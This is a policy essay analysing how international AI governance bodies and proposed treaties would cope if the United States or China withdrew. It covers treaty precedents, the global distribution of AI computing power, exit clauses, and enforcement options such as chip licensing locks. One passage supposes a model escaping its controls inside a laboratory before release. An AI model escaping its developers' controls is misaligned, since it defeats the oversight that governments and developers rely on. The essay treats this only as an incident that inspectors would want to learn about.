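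The best evidence that overlap protects against an exit comes from investment treaties. Governments have signed thousands of them, mostly between two states, and they typically let a foreign investor bring a claim against the host government before international arbitrators. Some governments withdrew after losing expensive cases. But Peinhardt and Wellhausen (2016) found in *Withdrawing from Investment Treaties but Protecting Investment* that foreign investors there kept most or all of their international legal protection because other treaties covered them. For example, a company can often invest through a subsidiary in a third country and use that country's treaty.

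Some of the protection after an exit comes from survival clauses, which work even if no other treaty exists. The Energy Charter Treaty, for example, continues to protect existing energy investments for 20 years after a state leaves, as ESIL's *A Moral Holiday* explains.

Overlapping treaties work well for investors because each offers nearly the same protection, and an investor needs only one. That protection is also easier to enforce than AI inspections would be. An investor who wins a case can ask courts in other countries to seize the losing government's commercial property there, but those courts cannot give inspectors access to a data centre in that government's own territory. A government that wanted to escape AI inspections could also give notice of withdrawal from all its treaties at once.

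### A substitute for the WTO's appeals body

The United States disabled the WTO's Appellate Body in December 2019 by blocking the appointment of judges. The body needs three judges to hear an appeal, and members appoint them by consensus, so one member's objection is enough to stop an appointment. The United States says the judges invented rights and obligations that members had never agreed to, and recently listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. On 24 November 2026, the United States rejected for the 102nd time a proposal by 132 members to start filling the vacancies, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026).

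A panel still hears each dispute first, but the losing government can now block the panel's ruling by appealing to a body that has no judges. Trade lawyers call this an appeal into the void. Kawase counted 32 disputes stuck this way at the end of February 2025.

In April 2020, less than five months after the Appellate Body stopped working, the EU, China and a group of other members set up the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). They used Article 25 of the WTO's own dispute rules, which lets two governments agree to arbitration. The United States therefore had no appointment to block. WTO Plurilaterals' *The MPIA* describes the procedure:

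- When two participants have a dispute, they sign an agreement to send any appeal to arbitration.
- Before the panel publishes its report, either side can ask it to suspend its work, and then has 20 days to appeal.
- Three arbitrators, drawn at random from a standing pool of ten, give a decision within 90 days.
- The decision binds both sides without the approval of the other WTO members.

The arrangement has grown steadily, and Cambodia's entry in September 2026 brought it to 62 WTO members with 60.4% of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026). The 62 include the EU and its 27 member states, which act together in trade disputes, so there are 35 separate participants. The arrangement covers a dispute only if both sides belong to it. If 60.4% is the participants' share of world trade, and they trade with outsiders in proportion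 to the outsiders' size, only about 36% of world trade takes place between two participants.

WTO Plurilaterals lists only two completed appeals in six years. In one, arbitrators largely sided with the EU against Colombian duties on frozen fries. In the other, between the EU and China, arbitrators reversed parts of a panel's ruling on Chinese intellectual property measures. Still, the second case suggests that the arrangement can handle a dispute between major economic rivals.

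The number of appeals may also understate the arrangement's influence, since governments that expect to lose may settle or obey. Costa Rica, for instance, accepted a ruling in favour of Mexican avocado exporters without appealing. Pelc (2024), in *Institutional innovation in response to backlash*, compared trade barriers between pairs of countries and found signs that the arrangement increasingly deters participants from imposing new barriers on each other. Countries that join may already be more inclined to follow the rules, which could explain some of this. But Pelc also finds that countries join mainly to be able to challenge their trade partners, so the participants are not simply countries that already get along.

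The MPIA cannot restore a working appeal process in disputes with the United States itself. At the November 2026 meeting, Brazil asked for a panel on American duties of 25% and 12.5% on its goods. The United States objected, which under WTO rules delays a panel only once. If Brazil won, however, the United States could block the ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which can no longer hear cases. Brazil's participation in the MPIA would not prevent this, because the United States does not take part.

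The other WTO members have therefore insured themselves fairly well against one another, but not against the United States, which caused the problem. Sumana and Van den Bossche (2025), in *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, expect the Appellate Body to remain inoperative for years and hope that the MPIA can eventually serve every WTO member. In their view, many of the reforms under discussion at the WTO would weaken appeals, so accepting them to bring the United States back could leave every member with a worse system.

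If a great power blocked the appointment of an AI agency's inspectors, the other members could inspect one another under a similar arrangement. This would require either a clause like Article 25 in the agency's charter or a new treaty. The members would still have no access to the blocking state's laboratories.

### Whether another body takes over

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas cite 2024 work by Haftel and Nadel, and by Reinsberg, that covers a wider range of organizations. It indicates that overlap with other institutions can help an organization last longer. This is encouraging for a network, but an organization that survives may still be unable to do another's work.

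*Governance abhors a Vacuum* (Dijkstra, Debre and Heinkelmann-Wild, 2024) comes closer to testing whether work passes from one body to another. It examines 26 major organizations that governments had closed. In 21 cases, other institutions took over legal arrangements or assets. Parts of the International Refugee Organization continued in the UN refugee agency, for example, and parts of the International Institute of Agriculture in the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization.

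A successor may inherit a library, staff or legal texts without doing everything its predecessor did, so 21 out of 26 is probably an upper limit on how often the work itself continued. Governments that close an organization together can also plan the transfer, whereas after an abrupt exit the remaining members might have to arrange it while the departing state opposes them.

### One state in several bodies

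The regime complex that Keohane and Victor described has since suffered a common-cause failure, when the American memorandum of January 2026 covered four climate and energy bodies at once. The United States has also pressured institutions it did not leave. IDDRI reports that in April 2025 the treasury secretary made continued membership of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank conditional on the fund dropping climate from its work and the bank returning to investment in fossil fuels. Both might have replaced some of the lost support for climate policy, but they depend on the same government.

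Something similar happened in health. The United States left the WHO and dismantled its own aid agency, USAID, between January and July 2025. In August it announced a $521 million cut to its contributions to international organizations, including the Pan American Health Organization, which is the obvious backup to the WHO for Argentina and other countries in the Americas.

These cases show that counting separate organizations overstates how much protection they provide. IDDRI thinks that American contributions to international organizations in 2026 could be only a quarter of their 2024 level, so bodies with unrelated tasks may have to compete for the same replacement donors. The cases do not prove that a single climate or health agency would have done better. The United States could have left that agency with one signature too, and the agency might have lost all its American support at once.

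Heinkelmann-Wild argues in *United Without the US* that those who take the lead in a UN institution after an American exit must be persuasive and win the support of members with money and power. If a great power leaves four institutions instead of one, the same few governments may have to lead the rescue of all four, so the institutions in a network share a risk even when their budgets are separate.

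### Bodies that look alike but do different jobs

If the United States had left only one of the four climate bodies, the other three still could not have replaced it. The IPCC assesses science, the convention provides a forum for negotiations, and the other two promote renewable energy. This division of labour protects against an exit in a different way from duplication. The table compares the two arrangements, using three bodies that each have a 30% chance of failing. When the work is divided, each body does a third of it.

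| Arrangement | Chance of losing some of the work | Chance of losing all of it |
|---|---|---|
| One agency | 30% | 30% |
| Division of labour, independent risks | 65.7% | 2.7% |
| Division of labour, half the risk shared | 52.5% | 15.5% |
| Full duplicates, independent risks | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Full duplicates, half the risk shared | 15.5% | 15.5% |

Dividing the work makes a total loss less likely and a partial loss more likely, but the average loss is still 30% of the work in each of the first three rows. This graceful degradation is valuable if two-thirds of the work is worth about two-thirds as much as all of it.

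Having several institutions sometimes gives much less protection, because each does a different part of the job. If one body inspects data centres, another judges whether the findings break the rules, and a third imposes penalties, losing any of them stops enforcement. With independent risks, such a network would fail 65.7% of the time, more than twice as often as one agency. It would fail less often if the bodies tended to fail together, because the same number of individual failures would then stop enforcement on fewer occasions.

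Separate bodies can also work against each other. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged replacing ozone-destroying chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons. These are powerful greenhouse gases, so the change made the goals of the climate treaties harder to meet. Cihon and colleagues use the case to illustrate what can go wrong without a central authority, and note that governments took decades to correct the problem.

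### Who pays for a spare

Full duplication is expensive. In the earlier example of ten states, a body cost 100 a year and gave its members a total benefit of 285. If that body had a 30% chance of failing in a given year, an identical spare with independent risks would reduce the chance of losing the 285 by 21 percentage points, worth about 60 a year. If the two bodies shared half their risk, the reduction would be about 12 points, worth about 35. Neither benefit would justify spending another 100 a year on the spare.

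A backup institution is more worthwhile when it costs little or when the first institution's failure would do great harm. The WTO arrangement is cheap because its ten arbitrators work only when there is an appeal. Investment treaties cost almost nothing to keep once governments have signed them. An agency that prevented a disaster might also be worth duplicating in full. If the original and its duplicate shared half their risk of failure, the agency's benefits would have to be at least eight times its cost.

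Inspectors are harder to keep in reserve than arbitrators, because they need current knowledge of how companies train and test models and would lose it if they waited years to be called on. Cihon and colleagues point out that separate AI bodies already have to compete for scarce machine learning experts. Poorer states and civil society groups also struggle to attend many meetings, so a network meant to reduce dependence on one great power may leave small members with less influence. National testing institutes could instead regularly check a sample of one another's results, which would give each some practice at the others' work and cost less than maintaining an idle agency.

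### How a network changes the decision to leave

The calculations so far assume that each body's risk stays the same whatever the arrangement, but states may behave differently in a network. Cihon and colleagues suggest that a great power may accept some parts of a divided system after refusing a comprehensive one. They cite the US-led Asia-Pacific Partnership on Clean Development and Climate, in which countries not bound by the Kyoto Protocol made voluntary commitments. Critics could reply that voluntary commitments gave those countries an excuse to avoid binding ones.

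A network of institutions also makes it easier for a state to leave any one of them. A state that dislikes a rule can move the issue to a friendlier body, which is called forum shopping. For example, developed countries moved the dispute over intellectual property from a UN trade body to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the WTO, over the protests of developing countries. According to Cihon and colleagues, the United States has led most successful moves of this kind.

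Duplication can reduce the risk of failure even if it makes each institution easier to leave. If two independent bodies could each do the whole job, the risk to each would have to reach about 55% before they were as likely to fail together as a single agency with a 30% risk, since 0.55 × 0.55 is roughly 0.30. In a network that divides the work, any increase in the risk to each part raises the average loss. If being easier to leave raises that risk from 30% to 40%, the average loss also rises from 30% to 40% of the work.

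Governments could test a proposed AI network by listing who supplies each body with money, staff, data and legal consent, then crossing one state off every list. Two institutes in different countries might both test frontier models but rely on voluntary access granted by companies in a third. If that third country's government ordered its companies to stop cooperating, both institutes would lose access at once, just as two offices of a central agency would. If one institute could test models that anyone can download, or learn about data centres from chip suppliers elsewhere, it could still do part of the work. It would be a useful backup even if it was smaller and less accurate than the body it replaced.

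## Measurements of how concentrated frontier AI is

Before removing a state from such a list, governments need to know how much it supplies. Most estimates put the United States' share of the world's AI computing power at about three-quarters and China's at 10 to 15%. Their shares are much closer when measured by number of models.

### Who has the computing power

The best-known figures come from the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). In 2025, the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15%, and all other countries had 10%.

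*Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates by the research group Epoch AI, reaches a similar result from customs records. Companies in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, so trade data show where most of them go. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that the American share of new computing power rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the chips but only 10% of the computing power, because many of its chips are less powerful.

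| What researchers count | United States | China | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of the 500 largest known clusters, 2025 | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| Computing power acquired since 2022, from customs and production data | 72% | About 10% | About 18% |
| Notable AI models, 2025 (UN panel) | 55% | 33% | 12% |

Counts of known clusters miss most of the world's AI chips. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) gives totals for October 2025 in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. The United States had 1,079,000, China 231,000 and the other G7 countries 79,000, for a total of about 1.4 million. But Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates from company revenues that chip designers had supplied 17.1 million by the end of 2025. The countries' shares may still be about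 right, since the customs records give similar ones, but they are based on less than a tenth of the total. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats cluster figures for China as lower bounds because little information about its computing infrastructure is public.

China also has smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates their number from both indictments and press reports about missing chips and the number and size of dealers in China's grey market. The combined estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Even 1.6 million would raise China's share of the world total only to about an eighth. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, say that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. If those chips deliver as much computing per gigawatt as OpenAI's,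 they amount to roughly 1.4 million H100-equivalents. That is near the top of Epoch AI's range, but it may include chips smuggled in 2026.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that a chip's location does not determine who controls it, because companies can rent computing power from abroad. Five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and some of it is in other countries. If the United States left an AI agency, the governments of those countries could still let inspectors into the data centers. But the owners might refuse to explain what the chips were doing, and the US government could order them not to.

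National totals also include many chips that are not used to train frontier models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a third of the world total. They used much of that computing power to serve customers. An agency that limited training could therefore focus on a few companies, but all five are American.

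### Money and models

Estimates of the investment gap vary even more. MeriTalk, citing the Stanford index, reports that private AI investment in the United States reached $285.9 billion in 2025, which The Next Web (2026) puts at 23 times the Chinese figure. Private investment leaves out government money, which matters more in China. Abecassis and colleagues cite forecasts that American companies would spend over $300 billion on AI infrastructure in the same year and China nearly $100 billion, a ratio of about three to one. That ratio is the better guide for an agency because it shows where the next data centres will be.

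Counting models makes AI look less concentrated than it is at the frontier, because a small but widely cited research model counts as much as the most powerful system. For 2025, the UN panel lists 59 notable American models, 35 Chinese ones and 13 from elsewhere, while Stanford HAI lists 50 American and 30 Chinese. Stanford HAI uses a list that Epoch AI's staff compile by hand and keep adding to, and credits a country with a model if any of the model's authors works there.

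Epoch AI combines many tests of ability into one index, and every model to lead it since 2023 has been American. In data to about early 2026, Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. The estimated gap depends partly on the method. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains that two models rarely have the same score, so researchers must compare a Chinese model with the American one just above or below it, or fit a trend line.

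The Stanford index instead concludes that the gap has "effectively closed", because the best American model led by only 2.7% in March 2026. This percentage compares scores of 1,503 and 1,464 on Arena, a site where users choose the better of two models' answers. It means little because the scale has no natural zero. By the usual formula for such ratings, a 39-point lead means users prefer the American model about 56% of the time. That lead is small, but people comparing short answers may not notice which model is better at the long research or hacking tasks that would worry an AI agency more.

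Both comparisons cover only models that outsiders can use. The UN panel notes that leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed the developers' own risk thresholds. The real gap between the two countries could therefore be larger or smaller than seven months, and an agency without access to the laboratories could not tell which.

Capability also spreads when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training. Anyone can then download and run the model, and no government can recall the copies. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. If a great power left an agency, the remaining members could keep using and testing the open models, but open weights would also undermine any limit on dangerous abilities within months. Abecassis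 and colleagues expect governments to block open-weight releases once the models threaten national security, so members could not rely on getting newer ones.

### How much leverage chip suppliers have

No country makes advanced AI chips alone. Nvidia in the United States designs chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the smallest circuits. According to the UN panel, each company has at least 80% of its market. South Korean companies are leading makers of the fast memory that the chips need.

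Losing access to new AI chips would hurt a country quickly because the world's stock of AI computing power has been growing 3.3-fold a year. After a year without new chips, a country whose stock had been growing at that rate would have only about 30% of the computing power it could have expected. China could replace little of the lost supply itself. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. It calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable fast memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

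China could retaliate. *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that China has about 90% of the rare earths that chipmaking requires and supplies more than 5% of American chipmakers' equipment and materials. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in chip supply as the United States.

Suppliers would find it much harder to put pressure on the United States. Taiwan relies on American weapons for its defence, and TSMC began production at its expanded American operation in 2025. Such leverage can also weaken with use. After Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, for example, South Korea built up its own suppliers (Liu, 2026, *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*). The Netherlands and Taiwan could therefore help keep China in an AI agency, but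 they probably could not keep the United States in.

### American shares in earlier cases

The American share of frontier computing power is about twice its share of the emissions that decided Kyoto's entry into force, and about four times its share of the WHO's funding. One way to compare these cases is to ask how much more the other countries would have to provide to restore the original total:

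increase needed = leaver's share ÷ (100% − leaver's share)

| Case | Leaver's share | Increase needed from the others |
|---|---|---|
| WHO funding | 18% | 22% |
| Rich countries' 1990 carbon dioxide, under Kyoto | 36% | 56% |
| Members' income in the original Trans-Pacific Partnership | About 60% | 150% |
| Largest AI clusters, United States only | 75% | 300% |
| Largest AI clusters, United States and China | 90% | 900% |

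The Trans-Pacific agreement survived in revised form, so an agreement can survive the withdrawal of a member with a large share. AI is a harder case than these percentages suggest. The WHO can use money from any donor, and under Kyoto a tonne of carbon dioxide cut in Germany helped the climate as much as a tonne cut in America. But if the other countries quadrupled their computing power and used all of it safely, an unsafe American laboratory would be no safer.

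### What one state's exit would remove from six tasks

An exit would do much less harm to some of an agency's work, and probably the least to scientific assessment. Only two of the UN panel's 40 members are from the United States and two from China, and the others could continue to review published research. China publishes more AI research than any other country, and the remaining experts could still read it. But only the leading state's companies can supply their unpublished results, which matter more as companies disclose less. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code.

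Setting technical standards is largely a coordination problem, like allocating radio frequencies. The remaining members have enough engineers to write the standards and could require foreign companies to follow them when selling in their markets. But the companies whose products most people use would no longer readily agree to them. The three largest providers of access to general-purpose models have over 60% of the market, so American companies that preferred a different standard might well get their way.

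If a major power withdrew, the remaining members would still see many AI failures, because more than a billion people use conversational AI every week. The OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology already keep databases of incidents, and the EU will require companies to report serious ones involving high-risk systems on its market. But if, before its release, a model escaped its controls inside a laboratory in the country that left, only the developer and its government would know. An agency would most want to hear about those incidents, because they could be early signs of worse ones.

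Testers could still examine open-weight models in full and query many closed ones as paying customers. In 2025, developers offered such query access, paid or free, to 45 of the 95 notable models. Testers would lose access to models before release and to the internal workings of closed models, which some methods for detecting deception require. The leading state could also order its companies to refuse foreign testers as customers. Even now, government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share, according to the UN panel.

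A major power's withdrawal would disrupt the sharing of AI's benefits less than it would disrupt testing. An agency could run open-weight models on its members' own computers, and no government could switch them off. For a school or a rural clinic, a model four months behind the best is usually good enough. The agency would lose access to the newest closed models, along with any money or discounted computing power from the state that left. Other donors could replace some of the money, perhaps through the Global Fund on AI that the UN secretary-general has proposed.

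A major power's withdrawal would most weaken the agency's ability to verify limits on training. If the United States left, inspectors could reach at most a quarter of the computing power in the largest known clusters, and if China left too, at most a tenth. They could monitor the rest only from outside. For example, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images, a model of the cooling equipment and company disclosures to estimate that a data centre in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, 7% as much as the largest data centre, which is in Tennessee.

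Outside estimates are too imprecise to rule out large amounts of hidden computing power. The estimated range for smuggled chips in China is 1.3 million H100-equivalents wide, more than three times what OpenAI used for all its work at the end of 2024.

This task depends on China more than its share of computing power suggests. If China alone left, inspectors could still reach up to 85% of the power in the known clusters. But the United States would then have reason to drop its own limits, so either state's exit could end the limits for both, even though the United States has five times as much computing power as China.

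### Whether middle powers could fill the gap

Abecassis and colleagues argue that middle powers, which they call "bridge powers", could build frontier models together. Training has a high cost that does not depend on how many people later use the model. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a shorter version of the argument, compares training to writing a book and use to printing copies. Countries could share the cost of training and each pay for their own use, much as European countries pooled their resources to build Airbus.

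They have several estimates on their side:

- The leading training run would cost $0.5 billion in 2025 and $6.6 billion in 2028, and the cluster for it $3 billion and $20.6 billion.
- The EU has committed over €20 billion to AI computing, including five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 specialized chips each by 2027.
- Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China.

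The researchers are the least certain resource. The 87 include anyone born in a middle power who now works for an American company, and many would have to give up high salaries and better computers to return. Abecassis and colleagues think that good pay and an inspiring project could persuade them.

The main objection is that frontier computing power keeps growing. OpenAI's grew about 17-fold in two years, to 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If each of the 500,000 gigafactory chips is as powerful as Nvidia's B200, which Epoch AI's smuggling figures imply is worth about 2.5 H100s, Europe would have 1.25 million H100-equivalents in 2027. That is less than three-quarters of what OpenAI alone was using two years earlier. OpenAI has also committed about $50 billion to computing for 2026, roughly double the EU's commitment.

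A coalition would have to keep expanding its computing power just to avoid falling further behind. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. Abecassis and colleagues accept that members would probably need to invest significantly more to keep up, but argue that they need not match American spending, because DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France came close to the frontier with less. Growth at the leading laboratories may also slow. Epoch AI notes that these laboratories have been taking a rising share of the world's chips, and that once this share is large, they can grow only as fast as chip production.

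Liu thinks that middle powers should stop trying to be self-reliant and should bargain jointly, using the parts of the supply chain they control as leverage. Bargaining could help keep China in an AI agency, or slow it down if it left. Pooling computers and researchers would let the remaining members test models and share benefits without American help, and they could do both well with models somewhat behind the frontier. Neither strategy would give inspectors access to American laboratories. A coalition that reached the frontier would also have its own laboratories to inspect, and its members would have to decide whether to limit them while the United States did not limit its own.

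## AI bodies and treaty proposals judged by what an exit would do to them

No existing AI body can limit what AI systems a great power trains, so the main losses from a withdrawal today would be information, money and influence. Proposed treaties would impose such limits, and their exit clauses differ on what a departing state must give up.

### AI bodies at the end of 2026

Only the UN bodies and one bilateral dialogue include both leading AI states. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss policy. Neither body can impose obligations on states. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026, but 117 states voted in favor.

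Each of the other bodies includes either the United States or China, but not both. The United States belongs to an international network of government institutes, founded in 2024, that compares methods for testing AI models. China leads the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 states signed up to in July 2026. The United States leads Pax Silica, a group formed in December 2025 to secure supplies of minerals, chips and other inputs for AI.

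| Body | If the United States left | If China left |
|---|---|---|
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | Reviews and meetings continue, with less access to American laboratories | Reviews and meetings continue, with less access to Chinese laboratories |
| Network of testing institutes | Shared methods remain, but access to American models is at risk | Not a member |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Not a member | Loses its founder and probably much of its money |
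| Pax Silica | Loses its leader, but the other suppliers could still work together | Not a member |
| US–China dialogue | Ends | Ends |

One advantage of having two rival groups is that no single withdrawal could disable all these bodies. But neither group could take over the other's work. The World AI Cooperation Organization could not get American companies to open their models to it, and Pax Silica's members want to depend less on China. In November 2026, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning objected to closed and exclusive "small circles" when a reporter asked about an AI supply-chain agreement that the United States had signed with nine countries, according to China News Service's *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026).

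### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US–China dialogue grew out of trade talks in September 2026 at which the two teams also discussed AI (Xinhua, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi then held a summit in Washington. It ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026), but the next day both governments announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a round due in November (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that China's one-page statement gave few details.

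The American aims became clearer before the November round. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) describes plans for the two governments to share testing methods and warn each other directly of serious incidents. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported a week later that they had still not said publicly who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after a warning.

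It is unclear whether the November round took place. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and, according to the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. His account in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) mentions neither a session of the dialogue nor a working alert channel. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026) still described the round as scheduled for that month. Meanwhile, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

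If either government left, the dialogue would end, but it has no treaty or secretariat, so a later government could easily restart it. Either government is more likely to stay in the channel without using it than to leave, and the other might not find out. Each wants to receive warnings, but sending one means admitting that something has gone wrong with its own models.

### The argument against a single central body

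Cihon and colleagues worried in 2020 that a central AI body would be slow to create and brittle afterward. In 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to agree to cut tariffs by 26%. In the round of trade talks that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree to a 38% cut. Talks on AI could be slow too, because a few states have much more at stake than the others and know more about the technology.

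They use "brittle" to mean that a central body may fail to adapt when the problem it handles changes, so that it "might break before it bends". A central body also gives companies a single place to lobby, although powerful companies can afford to lobby many bodies. They think an ineffective body is especially harmful if it survives, because it can block better efforts.

Past withdrawals support the last of these worries better than the fear of collapse. Organizations seldom collapse soon after losing a member, but some continue without doing their main job, as the WTO has since its appeals body stopped hearing cases.

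Cihon and colleagues also describe a trade-off between strict rules and wide membership. Negotiators kept the legal obligations in the Paris Agreement weak so that an American president could join without Senate approval, and the United States left anyway. An AI agency that weakened its rules to bring in a major power could also lose that power later and be left with the weak rules.

They think a well-designed central body could work well, and they do not conclude that fragmentation is better. They suggest that the main obstacle may be rivalry between states, which no organizational structure can remove. For example, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank may have been powerful mainly because the United States backed them.

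Later treaty proposals try to make an agreement easier and faster to change. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives control to an Executive Council that at first has only two members, the United States and China. A technical body could update definitions, subject to the council's veto. If either country withdrew while the council had only two members, the council would lose half its membership. Finke would instead let the agreement expire after five years unless members agreed on conditions for relaxing its limits or extended it by two years.

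### Two exit clauses

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want to halt progress toward superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks, until developers can build it safely. Their draft bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations. It also requires states to keep any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in a monitored facility.

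A state could leave on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardized its supreme interests. During that year, it would have to move its covered clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment to a council-approved place outside its territory, or permanently disable them. If it later tried to build superintelligence, other states could respond with "Protective Actions", which range from cyberattacks to military strikes. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these terms go beyond the withdrawal clauses they found in earlier treaties. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, requires only 90 days' notice.

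Finke's four-month notice period is meant to let members stay ahead of an outsider. It would be shorter than the notice periods in most of the 86 agreements covered by a study that Finke cites. Finke would not recommend any withdrawal clause if no outsider could catch up.

| | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 12 months | 4 months |
| Main purpose | Preventing a former member from building dangerous AI | Letting members stay ahead of an outsider |
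| The leaver's chips | Removed or disabled before it leaves | Stay where they are |
| Main deterrent | Sanctions, sabotage or force | Damage to the leaver's reputation |

### What a racing state could do during the notice period

A leading state that left the agreement to race would, unlike an outsider, already have data centres, because the agreement would let companies keep running existing models for their customers. It would only have to switch the chips in those data centres to training.

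Suppose that each H100 performs 400 trillion useful calculations per second. With 100,000 of them, about 6% of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, the time needed to reach the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft would be:

10²⁴ ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 25,000 seconds, or about seven hours

The draft lets small clusters operate without monitoring because a cluster of 16 chips would need about five years to reach the training limit. A million chips could do 500 times that much training in about two weeks.

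Under Finke's terms, a state racing to develop AI could spend the four months before its membership ended collecting data, designing its model, running experiments below the limit and building more data centres. It could then start training the day after it left. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would also ban research that makes AI more capable, but a few researchers with ordinary computers are much harder to detect than a large cluster.

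A longer notice period would not by itself reduce the leaver's head start. If a rival took three weeks to decide to leave too, it would be free to train three weeks after the first state, whether the notice period was four months or twelve. The drafters could remove this gap by releasing every member on the same day. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, one member's notice ended the treaty for all members two years later. That rule would prevent a head start, but one exit would also end the limits for everyone.

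The length matters more if the other members use the time to cut off the leaver's chip supply. At recent growth rates, the leaver would have about 30% of the computing power it had expected after a year without new chips, and about 67% after four months. A cutoff would put more pressure on China than on the United States. A state that planned its exit could also stockpile chips first.

All of this assumes that the withdrawing state obeys the rules until they no longer bind it. A state that badly wanted a head start could begin training in secret and give notice later or not at all.

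### Who could enforce the terms

Removing a leading state's chips would be a huge task. If three-quarters of the world's 17.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 were in the United States, inspectors would have to remove or disable about 35,000 a day to finish within a year. The draft makes this easier by gathering chips into monitored facilities beforehand. But a state that leaves in order to use its chips is unlikely to hand them over.

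The draft's voting rules would make enforcement harder still. The council must approve by consensus each special inspection of a suspected site, and the withdrawal article leaves a departing state on the council during its notice year. The United States could therefore announce its exit and veto special inspections of its own laboratories for twelve months. The drafters could fix this by suspending a member's veto as soon as it gives notice.

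China could still act alone, because the draft lets any single member take Protective Actions, which the council reviews afterward. As precedents, Scher and colleagues cite sabotage and air strikes against Iran and the bombing of Iraq, but neither country had nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An attack on American or Chinese data centres could start a nuclear war, so a country that had left might reasonably doubt that anyone would carry out the threat.

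Technical controls could make enforcement possible without an attack. Scher and colleagues suggest three options, though their draft includes none of them:

- Each power could install a switch in the other's clusters that would shut them down permanently.
- New chips could stop working unless several governments kept renewing their licences.
- Members could put important data centres in third countries, which could seize them after an exit.

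If chip licences lasted 30 days, a departing country's chips would stop working within 30 days of the other governments refusing to renew its licences, however long the treaty's notice period was. The difficulty is designing a lock that rival governments would trust. In *Part III* of a series on such hardware, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose that each device contain two security processors, one made by each bloc, and that it shut down if their outputs differ. Inspectors would also test a sample of finished devices. If they tested one in 1,000, they would have a 63% chance of testing at least one device from a compromised batch of 1,000.

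Older chips would lack these locks, and a withdrawing country could spend its notice period trying to break the newer ones. The politics may be harder than the engineering, because each government would have to let its main rival switch off computers that its own hospitals, banks and companies relied on. A government that wanted this power because it distrusted its rival might be unwilling to grant the rival the same power. Aarne and Petrie warn that a hidden flaw in a licensing system could also let one bloc restrict the other's chips in unexpected ways.

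### Three designs facing the same exit

If the United States left an AI arrangement after several years in order to race, the outcome would depend partly on what the arrangement does. Testing methods, technical standards and incident report formats are mainly coordination problems, while limits on training require restraint.

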